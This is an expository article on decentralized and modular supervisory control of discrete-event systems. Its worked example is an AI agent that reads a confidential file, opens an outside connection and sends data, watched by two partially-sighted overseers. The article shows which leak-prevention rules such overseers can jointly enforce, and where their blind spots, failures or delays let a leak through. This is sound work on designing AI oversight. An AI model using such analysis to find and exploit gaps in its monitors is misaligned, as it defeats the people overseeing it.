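# Decentralized and modular supervisory control with multiple overseers

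## The basic model of events, supervisors and vetoes

Supervisory control theory is a branch of control engineering concerned with systems whose behaviour is a sequence of separate events, such as a machine starting a job, a network losing a packet or a program opening a file. It is the study of how an outside agent, called a supervisor, can keep such a system within a rule. The supervisor can forbid certain events at certain moments, but it cannot make events happen, and there are some events it cannot forbid. Large systems often have several supervisors, each with a partial view of the system or its own rule, and the behaviour they allow depends on how their vetoes combine.

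### Origins

*Supervision of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1982) gave an early outline of the theory in two pages of a conference volume. The full journal paper, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, appeared in 1987. According to *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018), computer scientists had found this use of finite automata trivial, while control engineers had found it impractical. One anonymous reviewer said that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". A third journal eventually accepted the paper.

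The early theory put one supervisor over the whole system, but the number of states soon became a problem. A factory with N machines of k states each can have up to k^N joint states. Ten machines of five states each can have up to 5^10 = 9,765,625, and adding two more raises the limit to about 244 million. Designing a single central supervisor requires working with this joint model, so researchers began to split the supervisor into parts, each covering a few components or a single requirement.

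Besides size, another reason for having several supervisors is that sensors and controls are often in different places. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (Komenda and Masopust, 2015) gives the example of a regional traffic system with a blocked tunnel. The supervisors of the streets leading to the tunnel must close them, although some detect no problem on their own stretch of road.

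Industry has been slow to adopt supervisory control. As of 2018, Wonham and his co-authors knew of few realistic applications, though one, the patient support system of an MRI scanner, had more than six billion states. The basic model has hardly changed. *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) still starts from a plant, a specification and a supervisor. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) apply the same framework to the tool calls of a language-model agent. They treat tool results and human decisions as events that no supervisor can block.

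### The plant and its languages

An event is something that happens at an instant and has a label. The basic theory records the order of events but not the time between them, so a history of the system is a string of labels, such as "start, breakdown, fix". Σ is the finite set of labels, Σ* is the set of all finite strings over Σ, and ε is the empty string, the history in which nothing has happened yet. Any set of strings is called a language, a term from automata theory.

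The plant is the system under supervision. The usual model of it is an automaton: a finite set of states, plus a list of which event leads from which state to which. In symbols the plant is

G = (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, Q_m),

where Q is the set of states, q₀ is the initial state, and δ(q, σ) is the state that follows when event σ occurs in state q. If σ cannot occur in q, then δ(q, σ) is undefined. Q_m is the set of marked states, the ones that count as a finished task. Reaching a marked state does not oblige the plant to stop there.

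Cai (2024), in *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems with Hands-On Python Software Tool*, uses an office printer as a first example. The printer has three states: idle, working and broken. The event "start" takes it from idle to working. It returns to idle when the job finishes or the user stops it by hand, but a paper jam takes it from working to broken. The event "fix" then takes it back to idle. Cai marks idle and working as the good states.

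Two languages describe such a plant. The generated language L(G) contains every string that the plant can produce from its initial state. The marked language L_m(G) contains only those that end in a marked state:

L(G) = {w ∈ Σ* : δ(q₀, w) is defined}

L_m(G) = {w ∈ L(G) : δ(q₀, w) ∈ Q_m}

For the printer, "start, breakdown" belongs to the first language and not to the second.

The prefix closure of a language K is K together with every beginning of every string in K. Papers usually draw a bar over the K; in plain type,

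pre(K) = {u ∈ Σ* : uv ∈ K for some v ∈ Σ*}.

A language K is prefix-closed if it contains every prefix of its strings, so that pre(K) = K. Generated languages are always prefix-closed, because a plant must produce a string's prefixes before it produces the whole string, but marked languages often are not.

Prefix closure gives a short definition of a property that everyone wants. A plant is nonblocking if, from every state it can reach, it can still reach a marked state. Put in terms of languages, every string that the plant generates is the beginning of some string that ends in a finished task:

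pre(L_m(G)) = L(G).

The printer is nonblocking, since a repair always brings it back to idle. Cai then adds a fourth state, "junk", for a broken printer that its owner throws away. No event leads out of junk and junk is not marked, so the plant can now block. This kind of blocking, where no event is possible, is a deadlock. In a livelock, events keep occurring but can never lead to a marked state. Later in the book Cai renames the extra state "sold" and marks it. The diagram has the same shape as before, but the plant is nonblocking again, because whether a system blocks depends partly on which states the modeller marks as finished.

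### Vetoes and partial views

The controllable events in Σ, written Σ_c, are those that a supervisor can prevent. All other events are uncontrollable, written Σ_u, and the theory treats them as permanently allowed. In the printer example, Cai treats "start", "stop by hand", "fix" and "sell" as controllable, and the end of a job and a breakdown as uncontrollable.

An observable event is one that a given supervisor sees happen. The observable events form a set Σ_o, and this split is independent of the first one. A supervisor may see an event that it cannot stop, and it may also be able to stop an event that it would never have seen. What it sees of a whole history is the projection of that history, which is the same string with the unobservable events erased. In symbols, P maps Σ* to Σ_o* and works through a string one event at a time:

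P(ε) = ε, and P(wσ) = P(w)σ if σ ∈ Σ_o, otherwise P(wσ) = P(w).

If two histories have the same projection, the supervisor cannot tell them apart and has to treat them alike.

A supervisor, then, is a rule that fixes, for each string of observations, which events may come next. Formally it is a map V that assigns to each observed string P(w) a set V(P(w)) of enabled events, and this set must always include all of Σ_u. Wonham and his colleagues explain that the word "supervisor" was a deliberate choice, because engineers usually understand a controller as something that forces an action. The behaviour of the plant under supervision, L(V/G), follows step by step:

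- The empty string ε is in L(V/G).
- If w is in L(V/G), the plant can produce σ next, and V enables σ after seeing P(w), then wσ is in L(V/G).
- Nothing else is.

The supervised system is nonblocking under the same test as before, pre(L_m(V/G)) = L(V/G). Authors differ over which supervised strings count as marked. *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (Komenda and Masopust, 2023) describes two conventions. Marking is either inherited from the plant's marked states or assigned by the supervisor according to the specification. The examples below use the plant's marking, so L_m(V/G) = L(V/G) ∩ L_m(G).

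With several supervisors, each one has its own observable events, its own controllable events and its own projection. Number them 1 to n. Supervisor i enables everything that it has no power over and decides about the rest. In the standard arrangement an event may occur only if all of them enable it:

V(w) = V₁(P₁(w)) ∩ … ∩ V_n(P_n(w)).

Rudie and Willems (1993), in *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems*, also state that the conjunction of two supervisors disables an event if and only if at least one of them does. Under this conjunctive rule, every supervisor that can control an event can veto it. Other fusion rules, or ways to combine separate decisions into one, are possible.

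The last piece of machinery is parallel composition, which joins separate automata into one. An event that two automata share can occur only when both can take part in it, and both then move together. An event that belongs to one of them occurs there alone while the other stays put. Cai joins the printer to a user who can start a job, stop it, or collect the pages once it has finished. Three printer states and two user states make six pairs, but only four of them can ever occur; for instance, the printer never breaks down while finished pages are waiting, because this user collects them before starting another job. For languages L₁ over Σ₁ and L₂ over Σ₂, the definition is

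L₁ ∥ L₂ = {w ∈ (Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂)* : P₁(w) ∈ L₁ and P₂(w) ∈ L₂},

where P₁ and P₂ now erase the events outside Σ₁ and Σ₂. Shared events cut down the number of reachable pairs. If the components share nothing, the state counts simply multiply, which is how ten small machines come to ten million states.

### What a single supervisor can enforce

A specification is the set K of event sequences that the designer allows. A supervisor can often keep the plant inside K by disabling every controllable event all the time, but such a supervisor is useless. The interesting task is to enforce K exactly, so that L(V/G) = K for a prefix-closed K. An exact supervisor makes no false blocks (it never stops an allowed event) and no misses (it never lets a forbidden one through).

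Not every specification admits this. If the printer's owner demands that it never break down, no supervisor can help, because a breakdown is uncontrollable and can happen whenever the printer is working. The general condition has the name controllability. A specification is controllable if, after any history that it allows, every uncontrollable event that the plant can produce leads to another allowed history:

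pre(K)Σ_u ∩ L(G) ⊆ pre(K).

The left side is the set of strings the plant can generate that consist of an allowed history followed by one uncontrollable event.

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989), a survey, gives the basic existence theorem and a companion result for finished tasks. Both assume that the plant G is nonblocking and that the supervisor observes every event. For a nonempty K inside L(G), a supervisor with L(V/G) = K exists if and only if K is prefix-closed and controllable. For finished tasks, K is a nonempty subset of L_m(G), and a nonblocking supervisor with L_m(V/G) = K exists if and only if K is controllable and pre(K) ∩ L_m(G) = K. The second condition means that K must include every finished task that is a prefix of one of its strings, since a supervisor cannot stop a task from counting as finished.

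If a specification is not controllable, the supervisor can enforce its largest controllable part instead. The same survey shows that this part always exists and that it restricts the plant as little as possible. If the plant model has m states and the specification model has n, the computation finishes after at most mn rounds. Cai gives the example of a warehouse robot that must keep out of the area where people work. Traffic lights guard some of the passages, but one passage into that area has no light. Because the supervisor cannot stop the robot there, it has to use its veto well before the robot could do harm, turning an earlier light red so that the robot never reaches the unguarded passage.

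All this assumes that the supervisor sees every event. If it misses some, a further condition called observability must hold, which means that two histories that look the same to the supervisor never require opposite decisions about the same event. Co-observability extends this condition to several supervisors.

### The send example

A small example is enough to show most of what changes when one supervisor becomes two. An AI agent works on a computer under two overseers. ("Overseer" means the same as supervisor, and suits a person or an AI monitor better.) Three events matter:

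- *read*: the agent reads a confidential file. Only overseer 1 sees this.
- *connect*: the agent opens a connection to the outside. Only overseer 2 sees this.
- *send*: the agent sends data. Both overseers see it, and either can disable it.

Reading and connecting are uncontrollable, and each happens at most once, in either order. Sending can happen at any time, any number of times, and doesn't change the state. The plant is the parallel composition of a two-state automaton each for *read* and *connect* and a one-state automaton for *send*, so it has 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 states: neither *read* nor *connect* has happened, only *read* has, only *connect* has, or both have. Each further event like *read* or *connect* would double the number of states.

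All four states are marked. Blocking is then impossible, whatever the overseers disable, and the example isolates the matter of who sees what. In symbols,

Σ = {*read*, *connect*, *send*}, Σ_u = {*read*, *connect*},

Σ_o,1 = {*read*, *send*}, Σ_o,2 = {*connect*, *send*}, Σ_c,1 = Σ_c,2 = {*send*}.

The agent could be given one of three rules. Rule A forbids sending once both *read* and *connect* have happened, which is the natural rule against leaks if the danger lies in the combination. Rule B is stricter and forbids sending once either has happened. Rule C forbids sending while exactly one of them has happened. Rule C would be an odd choice in practice, but it is a useful example because it places different requirements on what the overseers observe.

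| What has happened so far | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | may send | may send | may send |
| only *read* | may send | no sending | no sending |
| only *connect* | may send | no sending | no sending |
| both | no sending | no sending | may send |

The history "*read*, *send*, *connect*" satisfies rule A but breaks rules B and C. The history "*read*, *connect*, *send*" breaks A and B but satisfies C.

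A single supervisor that sees all three events can enforce each of these rules exactly. Let K be the set of histories that satisfy the chosen rule. K contains the empty string, and it is prefix-closed because cutting off the end of a history cannot add a forbidden *send*. K is also controllable because each rule restricts only *send*, so the uncontrollable events, *read* and *connect*, cannot break it. The existence theorem therefore guarantees such a supervisor.

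Such a supervisor is also easy to build. It records whether *read* and *connect* have happened, looks up the matching row in the table, and disables *send* where the table has "no sending". Because it always uses the correct row, no forbidden *send* can occur. It never disables anything that the rule permits, so every allowed history remains possible. Therefore L(V/G) = K for rule A, and by the same argument for B and C.

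Two bits of memory are enough, but in the two-overseer version each overseer can keep only one of them. Overseer 1 sees a single *read* in both "*read*" and "*read*, *connect*", so it cannot tell them apart. Overseer 2 likewise cannot tell "*connect*" from "*read*, *connect*".

### Decentralized and modular control

The literature has two main settings with more than one supervisor. In decentralized control, several supervisors with different partial views enforce one common specification. *Think globally, act locally* (Rudie and Wonham, 1992) describes this setting as having global constraints and local controllers. Overseers 1 and 2 are in this setting if they must jointly enforce rule A, since neither sees both of the events the rule mentions.

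In modular control, designers build several supervisors separately, each for its own specification, and then run them together. For example, suppose one supervisor enforces rule A and another enforces rule C, both with a full view of the agent. Together they veto *send* in every state except the first, and so enforce rule B, though neither was designed to do so.

The usual motive for modular design is simplicity. Ramadge and Wonham's survey describes a factory in which two machines feed a buffer and a third takes parts out of it, with requirements about overflow, underflow and the order of repairs. A single supervisor for all the requirements has 96 states and 302 transitions. A few small supervisors running side by side have the same effect. Some of them do little more than count the full or empty places in the buffer.

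Authors use "decentralized" and "modular" inconsistently. Wonham and colleagues, in their history of the field, call an arrangement with one supervisor per specification "decentralized". Komenda and Masopust's 2023 paper uses "modular" for a plant made up of many small components. The difference between the settings matters more than the labels because they fail differently. Decentralized supervisors can fail because none of them observes enough to justify a veto that the rule requires. Even when modular supervisors each observe everything and work perfectly alone, they may conflict, meaning that their combined vetoes leave the plant in a state from which it can no longer finish.

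## When separate overseers can together enforce a rule

Overseers who each see part of a system can enforce a common rule exactly only if, whenever the rule requires a veto, at least one of them has seen enough to justify it. The formal version of this requirement is called co-observability. Cieslak, Desclaux and colleagues first posed the decentralized problem in *Supervisory control of discrete-event processes with partial observations* (1988) and solved it for prefix-closed specifications. Rudie and Wonham defined co-observability in 1992. Used without qualification, the term refers to the conjunctive fusion rule, under which a single veto stops an event. Other fusion rules have their own versions.

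### The condition

Two histories are look-alikes for an overseer if they have the same projection. A specification is co-observable if, whenever it requires an event to be vetoed after some history, at least one overseer can veto the event and has no look-alike of that history after which the specification allows it.

Komenda and Masopust write this compactly for any number of overseers. Take any history s in pre(K) and any controllable event σ that the plant can produce next but the specification forbids, so that sσ is in L(G) and not in pre(K). K is co-observable if, for every such pair, there is an overseer i with

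σ ∈ Σ_c,i and P_i⁻¹(P_i(s))σ ∩ pre(K) = ∅.

Here P_i⁻¹(P_i(s)) is the set of all histories that look like s to overseer i. The equation means the specification does not allow σ after any of them.

Rudie and Wonham's own definition, which Rudie and Willems reproduce, is for two overseers and compares three histories: the true history s, a history s′ that looks like s to overseer 1, and a history s″ that looks like s to overseer 2. For an event σ that both overseers control, it requires that

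if s ∈ pre(K), sσ ∈ L(G), s′σ ∈ pre(K) and s″σ ∈ pre(K), then sσ ∈ pre(K).

So if each overseer has a look-alike after which σ is fine, σ must be fine after the true history too. When only one overseer controls σ, the condition applies only to that overseer's look-alike, which is s′ for overseer 1 and s″ for overseer 2. Under a final clause, if the plant marks s, and s′ and s″ both count as finished tasks in K, then s must count as one too. This clause always holds when K is prefix-closed.

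*Know Means No* (Ricker and Rudie, 2000) restates the condition in terms of knowledge. In its model, based on modal logic, an overseer knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that fits what the overseer has seen. The overseers can enforce the rule only if, for each forbidden event, at least one of them knows to disable it. If none does, they may still know enough between them, so communication could help.

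### The existence theorem

Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2016), in *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, state the main theorem in its general form. Let K be a nonempty subset of L_m(G). Overseers with the given views and powers can achieve L_m(V/G) = K without blocking if and only if K is

- controllable,
- co-observable, and
- closed with respect to the plant's marking, meaning that pre(K) ∩ L_m(G) = K.

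Controllability is necessary for the same reason as with a single supervisor, but an event now counts as uncontrollable only if no overseer can stop it.

To see why co-observability is necessary, suppose it fails. Then there is an allowed history s and an event σ that is forbidden after s, and every overseer that controls σ has some look-alike of s after which σ is allowed. Each of these overseers must enable σ after its look-alike, because a single veto there would be a false block. Since it can't tell the look-alike from s, it must also enable σ after s. No overseer therefore blocks σ after s, which is a miss.

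The marking condition carries over from the single-supervisor theorem because vetoes can't change which histories count as finished, however many overseers there are. Suppose the designer in the send example wanted only histories that end in a *send* to count as finished tasks. The history "*read*" is a prefix of "*read*, *send*", and the plant already marks it, so it would count as finished whatever the overseers did.

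The three conditions are also sufficient, and the proof constructs the overseers. Each overseer enables σ if it has no control over σ, or if the specification allows σ after at least one look-alike in pre(K), so an overseer that is unsure lets the event through. An allowed event is never blocked, because the true history is among each overseer's look-alikes. When an event must be blocked, co-observability guarantees that at least one overseer with control over it is sure and blocks it. Induction on the length of the history then gives L(V/G) = pre(K), and the marking condition gives L_m(V/G) = K.

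The permissive default is essential because nobody can override a veto under the conjunctive rule. An overseer that vetoed whenever it was in doubt would permanently block allowed events.

### Rules A and B

Ritsuka and Rudie (2022), in *A Uniform Approach to Compare Architectures in Decentralized Discrete-Event Systems*, use the fact that a decentralized control problem splits into a separate problem for each controllable event. Each problem is to decide whether its event may happen now, given what the overseers have seen. The send example has one controllable event, so it has only one such problem.

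Rule B, which forbids sending once either *read* or *connect* has happened, is co-observable. If *read* has happened, overseer 1 has seen it. Every history that looks the same to overseer 1 also contains *read*, so rule B forbids sending after all of them and overseer 1 can safely veto. If *connect* has happened, overseer 2 can veto for the same reason. If both have happened, both overseers veto, though one veto would be enough. Rule B is also controllable and prefix-closed, so by the theorem the two overseers can enforce it exactly.

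Rule A forbids sending only after both events have happened, and it is not co-observable. After "*read*, *connect*", overseer 1 cannot rule out that the history is just "*read*", and overseer 2 cannot rule out that it is just "*connect*". Since rule A allows sending after each of these, neither overseer may veto. If both follow the permissive default, they never veto anything under rule A, and the agent can send at any time.

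The difference between rules A and B can be shown in a grid, where the rows are what overseer 1 has seen (*read* or no *read*) and the columns are what overseer 2 has seen (*connect* or no *connect*). Overseer 1 can forbid sending only in whole rows, and overseer 2 only in whole columns. To enforce rule B, they forbid sending in the *read* row and the *connect* column, which leaves one cell where sending is allowed. Rule A would require them to forbid sending in a single cell and allow it in the other three, and no choice of rows and columns does that.

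### The price of a compromise

If missing a leak is unacceptable, the overseers must enforce a stricter rule than rule A. Overseer 1 could veto every *send* after a *read*, or overseer 2 could veto every *send* after a *connect*, with the other overseer never vetoing. They could also use both vetoes.

| What has happened so far | Rule A | Only overseer 1 vetoes | Only overseer 2 vetoes | Both veto |
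|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | may send | may send | may send | may send |
| only *read* | may send | no sending | may send | no sending |
| only *connect* | may send | may send | no sending | no sending |
| both | no sending | no sending | no sending | no sending |

Let K₁ be the set of histories with no *send* after *read*, which remain when only overseer 1 vetoes. Let K₂ be the set of histories with no *send* after *connect*, which remain when only overseer 2 vetoes. Neither set contains the other, because "*connect*, *send*" is only in K₁ and "*read*, *send*" is only in K₂. Which set is better depends on whether the agent's useful work involves more reading or more connecting, which the theory does not determine.

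Adding to what either compromise allows would let the agent break rule A. Suppose the overseers allowed everything in K₁ and also one *send* after a *read*. Overseer 1 would have to enable that *send*, and overseer 2 would have to enable sending after *connect*, because K₁ includes such histories. If *connect* happened just before the *send*, overseer 1 would not notice, both overseers would enable the *send*, and the agent would break rule A. The same argument works for K₂ with the roles exchanged.

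The overseers could also compromise by taking turns, since both see every *send*. Overseer 1 would be responsible until the first *send*, and overseer 2 afterwards. This too satisfies rule A, and the behaviour it allows neither contains nor is contained in K₁ or K₂.

If both overseers are cautious, the agent may send only when neither event has happened, which is rule B. This is strictly worse than K₁ or K₂ alone because the second cautious overseer adds false blocks without preventing any more leaks.

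The example also shows that a union of two co-observable specifications need not be co-observable. K₁ and K₂ are both co-observable, since the overseers can enforce each exactly. Their union is exactly rule A, which is not co-observable. Every history in K₁ or K₂ satisfies rule A. Conversely, every history that satisfies rule A is in K₁ or K₂. If *read* came before *connect*, every *send* came before *connect*, so the history is in K₂. If *connect* came first, every *send* came before *read*, so it is in K₁. A history with at most one of the two events is also in K₁ or K₂.

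Rule A therefore has no largest co-observable part, because such a part would have to contain both K₁ and K₂ and so would be rule A itself, which is not co-observable. A largest controllable part, however, always exists. Cai and colleagues trace the problem partly to the word "or" in the definition of co-observability, which requires only that one overseer *or* the other be able to justify a veto. Overseer 1 can always do so in K₁ and overseer 2 can in K₂, but in the union there are moments when neither can.

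Rudie and Wonham also let designers specify a range, with a minimum that the overseers must allow and a maximum that they may allow. A solution exists if and only if the smallest prefix-closed, controllable and co-observable language that contains the minimum lies within the maximum. This smallest language always exists because intersections, unlike unions, always preserve these properties. With rule A as the maximum, a designer could put "*connect*, *send*" or "*read*, *send*" in the minimum, but not both, because overseers that allow both would also allow the *send* after "*read*, *connect*". The designer therefore has to choose which compromise to accept before using the method.

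### Compromises as equilibria

Overkamp and van Schuppen (2000), in *Maximal Solutions in Decentralized Supervisory Control*, object that a good minimum is often hard to state. Their example is the alternating bit protocol, which sends messages over an unreliable line and labels them alternately zero and one, starting with either. Any minimum that includes one starting label rules out the other, and the only minimum that allows both is the empty one, which leads to no satisfactory solution.

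They look instead for maximal solutions, such as K₁ and K₂, for which no other pair of supervisors obeys the rule and allows strictly more. To find such solutions, they use the Nash equilibrium from game theory. Two supervisors are in equilibrium if together they obey the rule and neither can enlarge the allowed behaviour by changing only its own policy. The send example fits their model, which has two supervisors and no marking, and in which each supervisor controls every controllable event that it observes.

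Two cautious overseers are not in equilibrium under rule A. As long as overseer 1 vetoes after every *read*, overseer 2 can stop vetoing, and the behaviour grows from rule B to K₁ with no leak. Overseer 1 could likewise stop if overseer 2 stayed cautious. But if both stop at once, each relying on the other, rule A fails completely. Overkamp and van Schuppen describe this as a cyclic dependency, since each supervisor's right policy depends on the other's policy.

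However, an equilibrium need not be maximal. In a different plant, the agent can send only after connecting, and the rule forbids all sending. Overseer 1 sees and controls only *send*, and overseer 2 sees and controls only *connect*. If overseer 1 vetoes nothing and overseer 2 vetoes *connect*, nothing ever happens. Overseer 2 cannot allow *connect* on its own, because the agent could then send. Overseer 1 can start vetoing *send*, but this permits nothing new while the agent cannot connect. This is an equilibrium, but the agent could connect without breaking the rule if overseer 1 vetoed *send* and overseer 2 allowed *connect*.

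Overkamp and van Schuppen therefore define a strong Nash equilibrium as an equilibrium for which every other pair of policies with the same resulting behaviour is also an equilibrium. The stuck pair fails this test because the behaviour is the same if both overseers veto, but overseer 2 can then relax its policy. Their main theorem is that a pair of supervisors is maximal if and only if it is a strong Nash equilibrium. If the supervisors observe no events in common, it is enough to check the most restrictive pair that produces the behaviour.

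They also give a procedure for finding an equilibrium. It holds one overseer's policy fixed, computes the best policy for the other, then switches, and repeats until nothing changes. Each step is an ordinary problem for one overseer and has a unique best answer. Starting from two cautious overseers under rule A, the procedure leads to K₁ if overseer 2 adjusts first and to K₂ if overseer 1 does. The procedure may never stop. In one example it ends quickly, but after they make two more events controllable, it approaches a limit without reaching it. If the procedure does stop, the result is an equilibrium, but it is guaranteed to be maximal only when the overseers share no events.

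### Testing for co-observability

The definition covers infinitely many histories, so they can't all be checked one at a time. But only the states those histories lead to matter, and Rudie and Willems's test relies on this to search for a counterexample. It assumes that the specification is prefix-closed and given as an automaton.

The test tracks the true history and one look-alike per overseer. For two overseers, each state of the search records four things:

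- where overseer 1's look-alike has led in the specification,
- where overseer 2's look-alike has led in the specification,
- where the true history has led in the specification,
- where the true history has led in the plant.

The true history appears twice because the test has to find an event that the plant can produce and the specification forbids.

The search builds the three histories one event at a time, keeping the look-alikes valid. If both overseers see an event, the search must add it to all three histories together. If only overseer 1 sees it, the search must add it to the true history and overseer 1's look-alike together, but may add it to overseer 2's look-alike at any point or not at all. The same applies, with the roles exchanged, if only overseer 2 sees it. If neither sees it, the search may add it to any one of the histories alone.

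The search has one extra state, which Rudie and Willems call the dump state. It enters this state on an event σ if the plant can produce σ after the true history, the specification forbids σ there, and every overseer that controls σ has a look-alike history after which the specification allows σ. They prove that co-observability fails if and only if some path leads to the dump state. An uncontrollable event that violates the specification would also lead there, so controllability needs to be checked first.

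For rule A the search finds a counterexample in three steps:

1. *read* happens in the true history and in overseer 1's look-alike. Overseer 2 does not see it, so its look-alike can stay empty.
2. *connect* happens in the true history and in overseer 2's look-alike. Overseer 1's look-alike stays at "*read*".
3. *send* is possible in the plant, and rule A forbids it after "*read*, *connect*". It allows it after "*read*" and after "*connect*", so the search enters the alarm state.

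The path shows the designer which histories the overseers confuse. Rule B has no such path. Whenever the true history contains *read*, overseer 1's look-alike does too, and rule B also forbids sending after that look-alike. Likewise, whenever the true history contains *connect*, overseer 2's look-alike does too, and rule B forbids sending there as well.

The plant and an automaton for rule A each have four states, so the search has at most 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 + 1 = 257 states. It can reach only 17 of them, 16 combinations and the alarm, because the true history leads to the same state in both automata and each look-alike must match the true history on the event that its overseer sees.

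For two overseers, this procedure takes time polynomial in the number of states of the plant and the specification, whereas the procedure in Rudie and Wonham's paper took exponential time. Each further overseer adds another look-alike to track, and the running time is exponential in the number of overseers, according to *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (Yin, 2026).

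### Related conditions

Co-observability has several relatives with similar names, and the send example separates them well.

Observability is the corresponding condition for a single supervisor. Rule B is not observable for either overseer alone; overseer 1, for example, cannot tell "*connect*" from the empty history. But it is co-observable, because each overseer covers the cases that the other misses. Rule A is observable for a supervisor who sees everything, but not co-observable for the two overseers who each see half. So co-observability requires more than a sufficient pooled view, but it does not require each overseer's own view to be sufficient. Cai and colleagues point out that when only one overseer controls an event, co-observability for that event is the same as observability for that overseer.

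Normality is stricter than observability. It requires a supervisor to be able to tell, from its own observations, whether the whole history so far is allowed. Formally, pre(K) = P⁻¹(P(pre(K))) ∩ L(G). K₁ is normal for overseer 1, who sees every *read* and every *send*, but not for overseer 2, to whom the forbidden "*read*, *send*" looks the same as the allowed "*send*". Unlike observability, normality is preserved under unions, so a largest normal part always exists.

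Rudie and Wonham proposed a decentralized counterpart, strong decomposability, which Cai and colleagues also call conormality. Designers can again compute the largest part of a specification that satisfies it, but the condition is restrictive. Overkamp and van Schuppen show that a strongly decomposable specification is normal for each supervisor separately, so in their setting one supervisor could enforce it alone. In the send example, the largest strongly decomposable part of rule A forbids sending altogether. If it allowed a *send* at the start, it would have to allow "*read*, *send*", which looks the same to overseer 2. It would then also have to allow "*connect*, *read*, *send*", which looks the same as "*read*, *send*" to overseer 1 but breaks rule A.

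Cai and colleagues introduced relative co-observability, which is weaker than strong decomposability but stronger than co-observability. It changes the definition of co-observability in two ways. Every overseer that controls an event must be able to judge it correctly, whereas co-observability requires only one to do so. The test also covers all histories in a fixed larger language, such as the original specification, not only those in K. With these changes, the union of relatively co-observable languages is also relatively co-observable, and Cai and colleagues give an algorithm for computing the largest relatively co-observable part. Unlike strong decomposability, the condition lets an overseer disable events that it cannot see.

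It also rules out any disagreement between overseers, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge as a shortcoming. K₁ depends on such disagreement, since overseer 1 vetoes while overseer 2 enables. Relative to rule A, the largest relatively co-observable part again forbids all sending. This seems a poor result in an example where having two overseers is useful only because they notice different things. The algorithm can do much better in systems where their views overlap more.

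### When an overseer fails

Co-observability requires only one capable overseer for each veto, so losing a single overseer can leave the others unable to enforce the rule. If overseer 1 stops working under rule B, no overseer vetoes a *send* after *read* alone, and the behaviour grows to K₂.

Takai and Ushio (2000), in *Reliable decentralized supervisory control of discrete event systems*, call a group of n supervisors k-reliable if it enforces the specification exactly even when any n − k or fewer of them fail. Liu and Lin note in *A General Architecture for Reliable Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems* that ordinary decentralized control is the case k = n, where no supervisor may fail. In this model, a failed supervisor stops vetoing. The model does not cover a supervisor that vetoes the wrong events.

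For k-reliability, every forbidden event must have at least n − k + 1 overseers who can each rule out the look-alikes after which the event is allowed. If only n − k could do so, all of them might fail. For the same reason, an event counts as uncontrollable if n − k or fewer overseers control it.

Under rule B with two overseers, surviving one failure means n = 2 and k = 1, so both overseers would have to be able to justify every veto, but after *read* alone only overseer 1 can. A designer could double the team, with two overseers who see *read* and two who see *connect*, all four able to see and stop *send*. Then n = 4 and k = 3, and every forbidden *send* has the required two overseers who can justify a veto. The team survives the loss of any one member, but not of every pair, since both overseers who see *read* might fail.

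When no k-reliable group exists for a specification, Takai and Ushio propose either computing a smaller specification that meets the conditions or keeping the specification and adding a coordinator. For the original pair of overseers under rule B, computing a smaller specification again leads to a ban on sending, because each overseer would have to be able to enforce the smaller rule alone.

Slow overseers create a similar problem. *Reliable Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems with Communication Delays*, by Liu and Lin, covers vetoes that take effect only after some further uncontrollable events have happened. An overseer must then rule out more, because its current decision may apply to a later situation. Rule B can't be enforced under such delays even if every overseer works. The overseers have to enable *send* at the start, and the agent can then read the file and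 send before any veto takes effect. With the same delays, a supervisor who saw everything couldn't enforce the rule either.

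## Rules for combining the overseers' decisions

Overseers 1 and 2 cannot enforce rule A under the conjunctive rule, where a single veto stops a *send*. If a single approval lets a *send* through instead, they can enforce rule A exactly with the same views and powers, but they can no longer enforce rule B.

### The disjunctive rule

Prosser, Kam and Kwatny proposed the disjunctive rule in 1997. Under this rule, a controllable event may occur if at least one overseer that controls it enables it. The set of enabled events is therefore the union of the overseers' choices, whereas the conjunctive rule takes their intersection. In *Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems for Bisimulation Equivalence* (2011), each overseer also disables by default every event that it does not control. Enabling such an event would always allow it under the disjunctive rule, whereas under the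 conjunctive rule it leaves the decision to the other overseers. Events that no overseer controls stay enabled under either rule.

An overseer in doubt should enable the event under the conjunctive rule and rely on the others to veto it if necessary. Under the disjunctive rule, nobody can cancel an approval, so an overseer in doubt should disable the event and rely on the others to approve it. Researchers call the two arrangements "conjunctive and permissive" (C&P) and "disjunctive and anti-permissive" (D&A).

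The matching version of co-observability is a mirror image of the original. K is disjunctively co-observable if, for every history s in pre(K) and every controllable event σ with sσ in pre(K), there is an overseer i with

σ ∈ Σ_c,i and (P_i⁻¹(P_i(s)) ∩ pre(K))σ ∩ L(G) ⊆ pre(K).

Whenever the specification allows an event, at least one overseer who controls it can use their observations to rule out every sequence after which the specification forbids it. Cai and colleagues note that this condition replaces ordinary co-observability in the existence theorem, while controllability and the marking condition are unchanged.

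Rule A forbids sending once both *read* and *connect* have happened, but allows it before then. An overseer that has not seen its own event knows that the two have not both happened, so it can safely approve sending. Once it has seen its own event, it cannot tell whether the other has happened, so it withholds approval.

| What has happened so far | Overseer 1 | Overseer 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
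| neither | approves | approves | may send |
| only *read* | does not approve | approves | may send |
| only *connect* | approves | does not approve | may send |
| both | does not approve | does not approve | no sending |

The last column is rule A, with no false blocks and no misses.

Rule B fails under the disjunctive rule. It allows *send* only when neither *read* nor *connect* has happened, but overseer 1 cannot rule out *connect* and overseer 2 cannot rule out *read*, so neither may approve and the agent can never send. The only safe policy is a complete ban, because any policy that allows a first *send* also allows it in some situation where rule B forbids it. By contrast, the overseers could fall back from rule A to K₁ or K₂ under the conjunctive rule.

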